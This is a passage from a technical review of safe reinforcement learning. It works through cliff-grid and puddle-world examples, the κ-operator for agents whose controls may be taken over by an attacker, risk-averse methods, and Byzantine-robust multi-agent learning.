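Being stuck on the left action is harmful only because the right action happens to be good. If the right action gave −100, avoiding it would be sensible. The agent cannot distinguish these cases because it has never tried the right action, so its value table would be the same in both. A low starting value therefore steers the agent away from untried actions whether they are harmful or beneficial.

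On the cliff grid, low starting values wouldn't even provide this protection at first. Suppose they are all −200. The robot moves right from A to B and receives −1. Since B has a value of −200, the target is −201, and the entry for moving right drops to −200.5, just below the untried actions. The agent still prefers actions it hasn't tried, because the low starting values reduce the value of the next cell as much as they reduce the value of the alternatives. Only the goal, where the episode ends, has a fixed value of zero. Until the robot first reaches it, the agent explores and falls just as it would have with starting values of zero.

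Discounting changes this. With γ = 0.9, the target for moving right is −1 + 0.9 × (−200) = −181, and the entry rises to −190.5. That is better than −200, so the agent repeats the move. If it steps off the cliff, the target is −280 and the entry falls to −240, so it doesn't repeat that move. A designer would want this behaviour, but it has two drawbacks. The first time the agent enters a cell, the four actions there are tied, so it still has a one in four chance of stepping off. And if the first move it tries in A is "right" and the first in B is "left", it will move safely back and forth between the two cells as both values rise, without getting closer to the goal, until a random action breaks the loop.

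To avoid falling on its first visit to the edge, the agent needs starting values that differ between actions, or another source of advice, such as a mentor it can defer to. Lowering every starting value equally gives the agent no information about where the cliff is.

Rashid and colleagues wanted the opposite of caution. Their remedy keeps the low starting values but adds a bonus for novelty:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

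Here N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and C and M are positive constants that set the size of the bonus and how quickly it shrinks. In the two-action example, with C = 1, M = 1 and a learning rate of 1, both actions start with a value of 1. If the agent goes left first, the value of "left" drops to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. "Right" still has its full bonus, so the agent tries it next and its value becomes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which means the outcome no longer depends on the coin toss.

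The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to value the next state in its update target. The second use matters in longer tasks because it draws the agent back to states with untried actions. For the tabular version, Rashid and colleagues proved a bound on the total reward lost relative to the best policy. They also showed that without the bonus in action selection, the agent can keep losing reward at a constant rate in some simple problems.

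The exploration bonus is useful where mistakes do little harm. On the cliff grid it would bring back the original problem, since an untried step off the edge gets the same bonus as any other untried step. Visit counts show which steps are unfamiliar to the agent, but the designer must decide whether it should explore or avoid them.

Rashid and colleagues add the bonus separately because starting values don't last in a neural network. In a table, an entry doesn't change until the agent tries that action. A network computes all its values from shared parameters, so training on one action can change the values of others. They illustrate this with ten networks that all began with an output of 3. After training on the same few data points, the networks gave very different outputs for other inputs. They worry that high starting values will fall too soon, but low ones could presumably rise too soon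 for the same reason, and a designer who relied on them for safety might not notice.

Later research has found the same problem in agents that are cautious for other reasons. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out that heavy penalties for early safety violations can leave an agent stuck with a mediocre policy. They propose giving the agent learned information about how safe each state is.

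### Generalising from known hazards

A person who has driven into a ditch can guess that driving into a wall would also be bad. An agent that stores its value estimates in a table can't generalize this way, because the entries are independent. Using a neural network makes this possible, but the agent may also generalize wrongly, for example by treating anything on a road as safe because everything on the road so far has been.

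Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether an agent could use this kind of generalisation to avoid a hazard in a new place. They built a small driving game with a two-lane road and a ditch on each side. The car can move up to three spaces per step but can see only two spaces ahead. It earns 1 point for each space it moves forward and loses 2 points for each ditch space it drives over. If it hits an obstacle, it loses points equal to twice its speed.

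During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they also appeared on the road. The agent received no rewards in the test and did no further learning, so it couldn't find out by crashing that obstacles on the road were bad.

The method begins by training 2,000 neural networks separately to predict the rewards in the training version. Their predictions agree where they have data but differ for an obstacle in the road, where they have none. Some networks extend the penalty for a collision in the ditch to a collision on the road, and others don't. Unlike the κ-operator, the method measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. It uses the disagreement between the networks as the measure.

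The agent then improves its policy over 100 rounds. In each round it draws N of the networks, uses each to estimate how well its current policy would do, and adjusts the policy to raise the average of the k lowest estimates. With N = 20, the agent uses only the lowest estimate if k = 1 and the average of all twenty if k = 20.

To see the effect, suppose the car is moving at speed 3 toward an obstacle. Changing lane costs one space of progress, so it earns 2 points. Driving straight on earns 3, minus 6 if collisions on the road carry a penalty. If 17 of the 20 networks predict no penalty and 3 predict the full one, the average for driving on is (17 × 3 − 3 × 3) / 20 = 2.1. An agent that goes by the average drives straight into the obstacle. One that goes by the worst prediction compares −3 with 2 and changes lane. (The proportions are invented, and the actual method compares whole policies,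 not single moves.)

As Mohammedalamen and colleagues made the policies more cautious, the car drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. With the policies based on the average, the car drove at full speed almost all the time.

The agent avoided this hazard before first contact, but only in a limited sense. Although it had never met an obstacle on the road, its training data covered everything that could happen in the training version, including collisions with obstacles in the ditch. Without any crashes in the data, the networks would have had no penalty to extend to the road. The agent also had an exact model of how the car would move, and only the rewards were uncertain.

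Another of their experiments shows a further difficulty for early training. The agent earned 1 point for correctly identifying a handwritten digit, or a safe 0.25 for asking for help. When shown pictures of clothing, which it had never seen, the most cautious policy asked for help 89% of the time if it treated each picture as a separate problem, but only 29% of the time if it had to serve the whole set of pictures at once. A single network that took the action with the highest predicted reward asked less than 2% of the time.

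But when the networks had trained on only 1% of the digits, about 600 images with slightly noisy rewards, preparing for the worst prediction no longer made the agent more cautious. The networks hadn't seen enough examples to learn that asking for help always gave about the same reward, so their predictions for the safe option were uncertain too. With 10% of the data, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set. An agent has to know a fair amount about what is safe before uncertainty about everything else can make it cautious, and at the beginning of training it usually doesn't.

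In a revised version of the paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) say explicitly that they are targeting an agent that has finished training and then meets something unfamiliar. They also list practical limits. The policy is still a table, and the agent has to evaluate it exactly against every sampled network in every round, which would be hard outside a small grid.

An agent can also use knowledge of hazards from earlier tasks when training on a new one. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) compares two ways of doing this in grid worlds, some of which contain lava that ends the episode. An older method used what it had learned from previous tasks to steer the agent away from danger, which kept the agent in the safe region around its starting point. The agent never completed the tasks and earned no reward. The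 newer method also trains a network to represent the agent's observations as numbers, with safe and unsafe states far apart, and uses this representation to identify where caution is needed. Its agent got further than the older method's and entered unsafe states much less often than agents with no safety mechanism, although the risk rose as it explored more.

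## Evidence from single-agent grid worlds

The hand calculations suggest that a pessimistic agent should start avoiding a stretch of cliff edge after fewer falls than an ordinary agent. Klima and colleagues ran two relevant experiments on the cliff grid. In one, they compared returns during training with and without attacks. In the other, they attacked agents that had trained for a long time without attacks.

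### The training experiment

The first experiment repeats an earlier one by van Seijen and colleagues and adds the two κ methods. It compares five algorithms: Q-learning, SARSA, Expected SARSA, Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ). All five explored with ε = 0.1 throughout, and the κ methods used κ = 0.1. Each algorithm ran at a range of learning rates in three versions of the grid:

- In the deterministic version, the robot always carries out the action the agent picks.
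- In the random version, a random action replaces the agent's choice 10% of the time, as a model of random failures.
- In the attacked version, an attacker takes over 10% of the time and picks the action with the lowest Q-value in the current state.

So κ is exactly right in the attacked version. The other two versions have no attacker, so allowing for one only adds caution.

Klima and colleagues measure early performance as the average return over the first 100 episodes, averaged across 300 independent runs. They measure converged performance over 100,000 episodes, averaged across 10 runs. They give 95% confidence intervals for both.

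The three versions differ greatly in how much an agent can gain by staying away from the cliff. The rough estimates in the table below are calculated from the probabilities alone, not taken from the experiment, and assume the agent already knows where the cliff is.

| Version | Chance of a stray step into the cliff, per move from an exposed cell | Falls from the start cell, per completed trip | Falls per completed trip along the edge |
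|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.5% | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Random | 4.75% | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Attacked | 12.25% | 0.15 | 3.2 |

Every route begins at the start cell, which is exposed, so no algorithm can avoid falls from there. Under attack, every agent loses about 15 points per episode to these falls. An agent that always took the edge route would lose over 300, so a cautious method can gain the most in the attacked version.

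Whether Q-learning keeps to the edge there depends on how it records a takeover. If it records the fall under the action that the attacker executed, it learns nothing about the risk of walking along the edge. If it records the fall under the action it had chosen, it treats falling as a chance result of walking there and moves away from the edge too.

### Early and converged returns

Returns were highest in the deterministic version, lower in the random one, and lowest under attack. In the first 100 episodes, the κ methods earned higher returns than the other algorithms, and their lead was clearest under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA. Klima and colleagues plot average return but don't count falls, so the higher early returns could come partly from finding the goal sooner rather than from fewer falls.

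It makes sense that Expected SARSA is hard to beat in the long run. With ε = 0.1, it already allows for its own stray steps and should settle on the 15-step route, one row back from the edge. It would then take two stray steps in a row to fall, and in the deterministic version this risk lowers its average return by only about 0.7 points per trip, whereas moving back another row would lower it by 2 points. Q(κ) with κ = 0.1 should still go to the far wall, because it plans for an attacker even when there is none. By this estimate, Expected SARSA ends up slightly ahead, by no more than about 1.3 points.

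The early lead fits the calculation for a single cell, in which Q(κ) responds to one fall by lowering its value estimate for the cell above the cliff several times as much as Expected SARSA does. But the experiment doesn't isolate that mechanism.

In the attacked version, the attacker picks the action with the lowest entry in the agent's own table, so it has no more information about the cliff than the agent does. Before the robot has fallen from an exposed cell, an attack there may just move it safely along the edge. Once it has fallen, "down" has the lowest entry, and every later attack there throws it off. An attacker with advance information about the grid would be much more dangerous in the first few episodes, and the early results don't cover that case.

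### Attacking agents that have finished training

For the second experiment, Klima and colleagues trained each algorithm for 100,000 episodes in the deterministic grid, with a learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.1. They then tested it on 50,000 trials with a fixed probability of attack in every state, and averaged over 10 repetitions. They varied this probability from 0.001 to 0.2 and set κ equal to it each time, so the κ methods allowed for the right frequency of attacks without ever having experienced one.

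The κ methods compared well with the others, but Expected SARSA or SARSA did about equally well over parts of the range. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the grid, which has few safe paths that also lose little reward. The κ methods had a clearer advantage in a grid with puddles that two agents cross together.

The earlier route estimates show why the cliff grid is a weak test. It effectively offers only three routes. For κ between about 0.002 and 0.04, Q(κ) should take the 15-step route, which Expected SARSA also settles on without allowing for attackers. This interval covers more than half of the tested range on the logarithmic scale that Klima and colleagues use.

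At an attack probability of 0.01, for example, an agent loses about 25 points per trip on the edge route and about 16 on the 15-step route. Q(κ) therefore gains roughly 9 points over Q-learning and nothing over Expected SARSA. At 0.001, the edge route is better, with a loss of 14.2 points against 15.1, if the agents stop exploring for the test. A correctly set κ then makes the agent take more risk than Expected SARSA, but the difference is less than a point. The κ methods should have a substantial advantage over Expected SARSA only at the upper end of the range, where two attacks in a row become fairly common.

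SARSA is harder to classify because it learned different paths at different learning rates and its results had wide confidence intervals. Klima and colleagues attribute this partly to the higher variance of its updates. A SARSA agent that happens to learn a path along the far wall will look well prepared for attacks, but a designer couldn't rely on SARSA to learn that path.

### Which kind of early safety the results support

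| Result | Attacks in training | When performance is measured | Sense of "before" that it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early returns, deterministic grid | None | First 100 episodes | Less early harm, with no attack seen |
| Early returns, random grid | None, but random faults | First 100 episodes | Less early harm, with no attack seen |
| Early returns, attacked grid | 10% of steps | First 100 episodes | Less early harm |
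| Converged returns | Depends on the version | 100,000 episodes | None |
| Test on unseen attacks | None | After 100,000 episodes | Safety before any attack |

Only the early results in the two attack-free versions come from agents that are both early in learning and have no experience of attacks. These results are evidence that planning for an attacker helps a new agent cope with its own random moves and with random faults. They don't show that the agent could withstand an attack at that stage, because it never faces one. Testing this would require stopping training after 100 attack-free episodes and then attacking the agent. Klima and colleagues attacked their trained agents only after 100,000 episodes.

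By then the agents had fallen off the cliff thousands of times. With ε = 0.1, any agent falls from the start cell about 2,700 times in 100,000 episodes, even if it otherwise stays away from the edge. A Q-learning agent that takes the route along the edge would fall roughly 30,000 times. So neither experiment is evidence that an agent can avoid the cliff before its first fall.

### Risk-averse methods that measure the route

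Several later grid-world studies replace the imagined attacker with a risk measure, a rule that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. The agent learns about those outcomes by experiencing them, as in Heger's worst-case method. A cliff grid is convenient because the agent's route shows whether it has become cautious, but you can't work out from its final route how often it fell during training.

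Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, study a measure in which the weight of a loss grows exponentially with its size. A parameter θ sets how fast it grows. Suppose a move has a 2% chance of losing 30 points and otherwise loses nothing. Its average is −0.6. For a single step without discounting, the exponential rule replaces this with

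−(1/θ) ln(0.02 e^(30θ) + 0.98)

The result is still about −0.6 with θ = 0.0001 but falls to about −29.6 with θ = 10, so at the higher value the agent treats a one-in-fifty accident as almost certain.

The experiment used a 4 by 12 cliff grid with a 30-point penalty for falling. The robot's chance of slipping was 2% in the row next to the cliff, 80% in the middle row and zero in the top row. Training lasted 500 episodes in each of 10 independent runs. Ordinary Q-learning favoured the short route next to the cliff. One of the two exponential methods, with θ = 0.0001, behaved much like ordinary Q-learning. With θ = 10, both exponential methods favoured routes further from the cliff, and the simpler one gave more consistent routes across runs.

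These results concern only the final route. The design rules out any benefit during training, because all the agents collected their experience with a fixed policy, whatever they were learning. An agent that had learned that the edge was dangerous kept visiting it as often as before. The paper's main theorems concern how quickly the value estimates become accurate, and they don't limit the number of accidents. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error in the estimates is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates, so halving it takes about four times as many updates.

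*Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) also evaluates its agents after training, using ten converged policies for each algorithm on a cliff grid. Its risk-seeking agents, which give good outcomes extra weight, had higher average returns than the risk-neutral agents but could still fall off the cliff, with a worst return of −123. A higher average return can therefore hide a bad worst case, and this could also be true of the average returns in the κ experiments.

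Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, come closer to measuring early learning. An actor-critic method improves a policy (the actor) using separate value estimates (the critic). Luo and Delage make the critic pessimistic by using either conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or an expectile. CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, here the worst 10%. The expectile gives more weight to outcomes that are worse than expected. In their cliff experiment, these outcomes have a weight of 0.95 when the estimate is updated, while better-than-expected outcomes have a weight of 0.05.

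In the cliff grid, an agent moving sideways directly above the cliff has a 20% chance of sliding into it, losing 100 points and ending the episode. The average loss from the slide alone is 20 points, compared with about 83 under the expectile and 100 under CVaR. Part of the next row up is also slippery, with a 10% chance of sliding down toward the edge. A risk-neutral agent should still use that row, while a risk-averse one should take a longer path further up.

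During training, Luo and Delage sampled 10 trips at a time and recorded the share that took the longer path. Both of their methods learned to take it, as did an earlier expectile method, though more slowly. Luo and Delage attribute the difference in speed to their methods' reuse of past experience, whereas the earlier method discards its data after each update.

This study measured how soon the agents became cautious, but not how often they fell before that. The agents also had to experience slides to learn from them, whereas a κ agent can account for a takeover it has never seen.

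Luo and Delage average over the agent's own random choices and apply the risk measure only to what the environment does. They argue that counting exploration as a source of risk might discourage the agent from exploring. This is reasonable if the aim is a good final policy, but the choice also affects early safety. In the deterministic cliff grid, exploration is the only source of deviations, so an agent that averages over it is about as cautious as Expected SARSA.

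### Counting failures during training

In *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Shahrooei and Baheri (2025) counted failures directly. Their method adds a risk penalty to SARSA when the agent chooses an action, whereas the κ-operator influences that choice only through the values.

The agent prefers actions whose estimated values don't need much correction. To measure this, the method turns the current Q-values in a state into shares that add up to 1, and does the same with the update targets. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving material at the lowest cost, then gives the cheapest way of rearranging one set of shares into the other. The risk score U of an action is the net amount that has to move to or from it, divided by a measure of the total mismatch in that state. The agent favours the action with the highest value of

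Q(s, a) − βU(s, a)

where β sets how much weight risk gets. In an example from the paper, one action has a Q-value of 0.4 and a risk score of 0.62, and another has 0.3 and 0.37. With β = 0.5 they come to 0.09 and 0.115, so the agent gives up the higher value for the more predictable action.

Shahrooei and Baheri describe this as a measure of randomness in the environment, which more data can't remove. That seems only partly right, since estimates also differ from their targets when the agent hasn't learned much yet. The score depends on the agent's experience, so it can't single out a cliff the agent has never encountered.

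Their cliff grid has an extra hazard, a trap region that forces the robot downward until it ends up in the cliff. A fall costs 49 points and reaching the goal earns 101. They ran a small grid with low and high uncertainty and a larger one with high uncertainty, and reported the average number of failures:

| Grid | SARSA | Q-learning | Risk-averse SARSA | Reduction against SARSA | Reduction against Q-learning |
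|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7, low uncertainty | 72.74 | 61.46 | 21.74 | 70% | 65% |
| 10 × 7, high uncertainty | 196.94 | 77.56 | 30.14 | 85% | 61% |
| 30 × 21, high uncertainty | 523.64 | 362.66 | 196.48 | 62% | 46% |

The percentages here are calculated from Shahrooei and Baheri's counts. In their text, they report reductions of only 35% and 30% for the first grid and say that the reductions are larger for the other two grids, but neither statement matches the counts.

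The period the counts cover is also unclear. The returns published beside them are averages over the last 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can't contain 72 failures if each fall ends an episode, so the counts presumably cover all of training. If so, they are fairly direct evidence that a cautious method can reduce total harm during training, although they don't separate the early part from the rest.

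The comparison with Q-learning probably deserves more weight than the one with SARSA, which may just have been a weak baseline. Ordinary SARSA failed more often than Q-learning in all three grids, the reverse of the usual pattern on a cliff, and most of its episodes in the small grids ended without reaching the goal.

The advantage nearly disappeared in another of Shahrooei and Baheri's tasks, where a rover crosses a grid without seeing exactly where the obstacles are. With low uncertainty, the risk-averse version hit obstacles about 5% less often than the ordinary one (2,663 collisions against 2,806). With high uncertainty, the difference was 1%, and the average return was slightly worse. Shahrooei and Baheri explain that when different places look alike to the agent, its value estimates and the risk scores that depend on them become unreliable. On the largest grid, they list exactly the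 same number of collisions for both methods, 30,026.71, which looks like a copying error.

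## Agents that allow for a partner's deviation

An agent that acts correctly can still come to harm if a partner makes a mistake, breaks down or falls under an attacker's control. Klima and colleagues extended the κ-operator to pairs of agents to allow for this.

They tested it in a task called puddle world. A robot starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach the bottom right corner without stepping in a puddle. Two agents share its controls. One can move the robot up or down, or leave its row unchanged. The other can move it left, right or two cells to the right, or leave its column unchanged. The robot carries out both actions at once, so "down" and "right" together make a diagonal move. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a puddle gives −100 and sends the robot back to the start.

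Both agents receive the same reward and can communicate freely while they learn, so they share one Q-table. It has an entry Q(s, a₁, a₂) for every pair of actions in every cell, or 12 per cell, compared with 4 on the cliff grid. To find out what a partner's deviation would do, an agent can hold its own action fixed and look up the value for each action the partner might take.

The larger table also gives inexperienced agents more ways to have an accident. On the cliff grid, eleven steps lead into the whole ten-cell cliff. In puddle world, as many can lead into a single isolated puddle, because the robot can enter it from eleven nearby cells, using a different pair of actions from each. New agents might therefore have to fall into one puddle eleven times before the table includes every way in.

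### What the healthy agent does during an attack

Let κ be the probability that an attacker takes over one of the two agents at a given step, with each agent equally likely to be taken over. The value of a state then depends on what the other agent does during the attack, and Klima and colleagues made two different assumptions about this.

The earlier one comes from a workshop paper by Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018), *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*. Let a₁* and a₂* be the pair of actions with the highest Q-value in state s. The value of the state is

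V(s) = (1 − κ) Q(s, a₁*, a₂*) + (κ/2) min_a₁ Q(s, a₁, a₂*) + (κ/2) min_a₂ Q(s, a₁*, a₂)

Most of the time the agents carry out their plan. With probability κ/2, an attacker replaces agent 1's action with the most damaging one available. The last term covers the same attack on agent 2. In both cases, the other agent carries out its half of the plan as if it were unaware of the attack.

The 2019 paper prints a different target for Q(κ):

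V(s) = (1 − κ) max_a₁ max_a₂ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min_a₁ max_a₂ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min_a₂ max_a₁ Q(s, a₁, a₂)

Here the healthy agent picks its best reply to each action the attacker might take. In effect, it sees the deviation and corrects for it within the same step.

An invented payoff table shows how much this matters. Each agent can choose X, Y or Z, and the entries are Q-values for a single state.

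| | Agent 2: X | Agent 2: Y | Agent 2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: X | 10 | −30 | 5 |
| Agent 1: Y | −30 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent 1: Z | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The best pair is X–X, worth 10. Suppose κ is 0.2. Under the 2018 target, an attacker who takes over either agent switches it to Y while the other stays on X, which gives a value of −30, so the state is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) + 0.1 × (−30) = 2.

Under the 2019 target, the healthy agent can answer Y with Z, which gives 5. If the attacker chooses X or Z, the best replies give 10 or 7, so Y is still the most damaging attack. The state is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.

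So the same 20% chance of an attack lowers the value of the state by 8 points in one version and by 1 in the other. The 2019 figure is right if the team has an alarm that goes off before the healthy agent commits to an action, but much too optimistic if it has no alarm.

Suppose a puddle in puddle world lies diagonally below and to the right of the robot, and the agents plan to move straight right. An attacker takes over the vertical controls and chooses "down". The robot lands in the puddle if the horizontal agent still moves right, but lands on dry ground if that agent can react in time and leave the column unchanged. The 2019 target therefore gives little weight to small puddles that a partner could steer around at the last moment.

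A footnote in the 2019 paper describes the order of the minimum and maximum as representing an all-knowing attacker who moves last, but in the formula the healthy agent moves last, in reply to the attacker. This makes no difference in the payoff table, because a healthy agent that knew its partner had been taken over, but not what the attacker would do, would choose Z and still be sure of at least 5. The order does matter a great deal if, for example, two agents get 0 for matching actions and −100 for different ones. A healthy agent that moves last then always gets 0, while an attacker that moves last can always force −100.

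Two-agent Expected SARSA(κ) doesn't have this ambiguity. In both papers, the healthy agent follows its usual policy, including random exploration, while the attacker takes the most harmful action. The next table gives the value of the example state under each method, with ε = 0.1 and the two agents exploring independently where the method allows for it.

| Method | Value of the state |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 |
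| Q(κ), 2019 target as printed | 9 |
| Expected SARSA | 7.2 |
| Q(κ), 2018 target | 2 |
| Expected SARSA(κ) | 0.2 |

The 2019 version of Q(κ) comes out less cautious than ordinary Expected SARSA, which does not account for attackers. With a single agent, Expected SARSA(κ) approaches Q(κ) as exploration fades, but with two agents in this state it approaches 2, the value under the 2018 target, rather than the 2019 Q(κ) value.

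### A cautious value and an incautious choice

If the game in the payoff table ends after one move, there is no next state to value. The update target is then just the reward, so κ has no effect on what the agents learn. Q(κ) picks X–X because that pair has the highest payoff in the table.

X–X is a poor choice if a partner might deviate. With κ = 0.2 and a healthy agent that can't react, its expected payoff is 2. Z–Z gives 7 when no attack occurs and 5 when an attacker switches either agent to X or Y, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6. By choosing Z–Z, the agents give up 3 points in normal play but avoid the risk of −30. In general, the expected payoff is 10 − 40κ for X–X and 7 − 2κ for Z–Z, so Z–Z is better when κ is above about 0.08.

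An agent's action determines how much harm its partner can do, so the immediate risk depends on which action the agent picks. The single robot on the cliff edge could ignore the immediate risk of a takeover when choosing an action, because that risk was the same for every action.

In a longer task, the operator can still lead the team to avoid this state if the alternatives are worth more than 2. But the 2018 target then undervalues the state, since a team that played Z–Z there could expect 6.6. A target that used the pair with the best value after allowing for attacks would fix both problems.

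### Agents that cannot communicate

The 2018 paper also has a version for agents that can't communicate. Each one keeps its own table over pairs of actions and watches what its partner does. It assumes that the partner will repeat its most frequent action, â₂, which is a simple form of a learning rule called fictitious play. Agent 1's value for a state is then

V(s) = (1 − κ/2) max_a₁ Q(s, a₁, â₂) + (κ/2) min_a₁ Q(s, a₁, â₂)

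Agent 1 allows only for an attack on itself. Klima and colleagues explain that the two tables may differ, so neither agent can work out what an attack on the other would look like. If agent 2 usually plays X in the payoff table, agent 1 values the state at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. It subtracts 4 points for its own possible deviation and nothing for its partner's, although the partner is equally likely to deviate and would do as much damage.

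### Convergence with two agents

In the 2019 paper, Klima and colleagues proved that both two-agent methods converge to a single set of robust values if κ is constant and, for Expected SARSA(κ), ε is also constant. The agents must share all their information during learning so that they build the same table.

The proof extends the single-agent argument about non-expansions, operations that never enlarge the difference between two tables. If two joint tables differ by at most d in every entry, the maximum in each row differs by at most d, and so does the minimum of those maxima. The target is an average of such quantities with weights 1 − κ, κ/2 and κ/2, which add up to 1, so it also differs by at most d.

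This argument doesn't work for the 2018 target, which depends on which pair of actions is best. If the value of Z–Z in the payoff table rises from 7 to 9.9, X–X is still the best pair and the state is still worth 2. If Z–Z rises by another 0.2, to 10.1, the agents switch to it and the state's value jumps by about 7, to 0.8 × 10.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.08.

That may be why the target changed between the two papers. Learning with the 2018 target may still settle, but this proof can't show that it does. Expected SARSA(κ) seems to have the same problem, because a small change in the table can also switch the policy the healthy agent follows. The 2019 proof treats that case as covered, which looks doubtful.

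### Results in puddle world

The 2018 experiments used a harsher puddle, which took away 1,000 points. Klima and colleagues trained every method for 200,000 episodes without attacks and then tested it on 50,000 episodes with attacks. The probability of an attack ranged from 0.001 to 0.2, and κ always equaled that probability.

With communication, Q-learning found a 6-step path. Q(κ) also found a 6-step path at κ = 0.001 and κ = 0.01, but its path stayed further from the puddles. At κ = 0.1, it took an 8-step path that stayed even further away. Q(κ) did better than Q-learning under attack, both with and without communication. Expected SARSA(κ) did at least as well as Expected SARSA and much better than SARSA. Without communication, SARSA often never reached the goal, and even the best quarter or so of its runs did far worse than the κ methods.

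Unlike the 2019 paper, the 2018 paper also counts accidents. Agents trained with the worst methods stepped in a puddle in up to roughly 5% of test episodes with communication and 10% without. These figures measure harm directly, but they all come from agents that had finished training.

For the 2019 paper, Klima and colleagues repeated their cliff-grid experiments in puddle world, with the smaller loss of 100 points. The κ methods again had the highest average returns over the first 100 episodes, most clearly when attacks occurred during training. Over 100,000 episodes, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and at least matched Expected SARSA. In the separate test, where agents trained without attacks and then faced them, the κ methods were clearly ahead, and Q(κ) was best at every attack probability from 0.001 to 0.2.

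This lead was clearer than the one on the cliff grid, and Klima and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of available paths. Puddle world has several paths that differ in both length and safety, and some of the safer ones are no longer than the others. Q-learning does not favor one 6-step path over another, but a κ of only 0.001 is enough to break the tie and give the agents some protection without lengthening their path.

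An adjustable level of caution is also more useful when there are more paths. With ε fixed at 0.1, Expected SARSA is equally cautious whether attacks are rare or common, whereas Q(κ) can change its path as κ changes.

The early returns are the only evidence here about new agents. As on the cliff grid, they don't show how often the robot had an accident.

### What the shared table assumes

The method depends on both agents having the same reward. One table is then enough to find the best joint plan, the worst attack on agent 1, and the worst attack on agent 2. If the agents had different aims, or the attacker had aims of its own, one table would not be enough.

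In 2018, Klima and colleagues sketched a remedy in which the agent learns a separate Q-function for each possible controller. It would learn them all from its own experience, giving more weight to actions that the other controller would take more often than the agent does. This could make learning erratic. If an attacker would certainly take an action that the agent tries only 2.5% of the time, each experience of that action gets a weight of 40.

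The targets also assume that an attacker controls only one agent at a time, so a puddle that the robot could enter only if both axes went wrong together has no effect on the value. Klima and colleagues regard both this restriction and the limit of two agents as easy to remove. In principle they are, but the table grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have over a million joint actions in every state, and the team would have to learn which of them are harmful.

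### Hidden and hostile teammates

The κ model treats each takeover as a separate event, but a hacked robot is likely to stay hacked. Its teammates may not know which robot has been hacked, and it may behave normally until it can do the most damage. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine failure.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, gave each agent a hidden type, cooperative or hostile, fixed for the whole episode. They assumed that at most one agent is hostile. The cooperative agents start with a prior probability that each teammate is hostile and revise it as they watch their teammates act.

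Unlike κ, these beliefs directly affect the choice of action. In the payoff table, suppose agent 2 expects a cooperative partner to play X and a hostile one to choose the action that gives agent 2 the lowest payoff. If p is the probability that the partner is hostile, X has an expected payoff of 10 − 40p, while Z yields 5 with either partner. Agent 2 should switch to Z once p rises above 1/8, and it can return to X if the partner turns out to be trustworthy.

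Li and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a policy based on such beliefs does at least as well against the worst attacker as one that relies on the prior throughout. The proof depends on the beliefs eventually converging to the truth, so its guarantee doesn't cover a teammate that attacks at the start of an episode, before the others have seen it do anything suspicious.

The agents can't calculate these beliefs exactly because they don't know their teammates' policies, so a neural network estimates the beliefs. The network trains on episodes in which the designer knows which agent is hostile, and the attacker learns its own policy in the same episodes. These agents therefore experience attacks during training, whereas agents in the κ approach prepare for attacks without experiencing any.

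The experiments used a small matrix game, a food-gathering game and a battle in the video game StarCraft II. In the battle, four agents fight three opponents, and one of the four may be a traitor. Against two older methods, the traitor could walk away from the fight and draw two teammates after it, leaving the last one to face all three opponents alone. Against a version of the new method without beliefs, the traitor moved forward as if to help. Two damaged teammates retreated, expecting it to cover them, which exposed a third. Agents with beliefs kept concentrating their fire and protecting damaged teammates.

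Averaged over several kinds of attack and fault, the rewards were about 6% higher than those of the other methods in the two simpler games and 25% higher in StarCraft II. But Li and colleagues trained each team first, froze its policy, and then trained a new attacker against it, so the results measure how well a finished team withstands an attack. The losses early in training took place in a simulator, where they did no harm.

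### Charging for exposure during learning

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that has to learn while some of its members are already compromised. A central learner announces a joint action, and the compromised agents, who see this plan, may secretly replace their own parts of it. The learner sees its plan, the reward and the next state, but never the actions the agents actually carried out. A κ agent in that position couldn't record a bad result under the action that caused it.

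Sun and Wang measure "security regret". For each episode, they take the best return that any policy could guarantee against the worst attack and subtract the return that the learner's current policy could guarantee. They then add up these differences over all of training. A policy that is vulnerable to attack adds to the regret even if the attacker does nothing, just as a robot walking along a cliff edge is at risk even while its motors work. This measure fits the first meaning of early safety, being safe before any loss of control, and it covers every policy the team uses while it learns.

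Suppose agent 2 in the payoff table is compromised. The team announces X–X in every episode, and the attacker follows the plan for now. Agent 1 could guarantee 5 by playing Z but guarantees only −30 by playing X, so the security regret is 35 points per episode. Sun and Wang split this regret into two parts. The "return regret" is the best guarantee minus the 10 points the team actually receives, or 5 − 10 = −5. The "response gap" is the team's actual return minus the worst return the attacker could have caused, or 10 − (−30) = 40.

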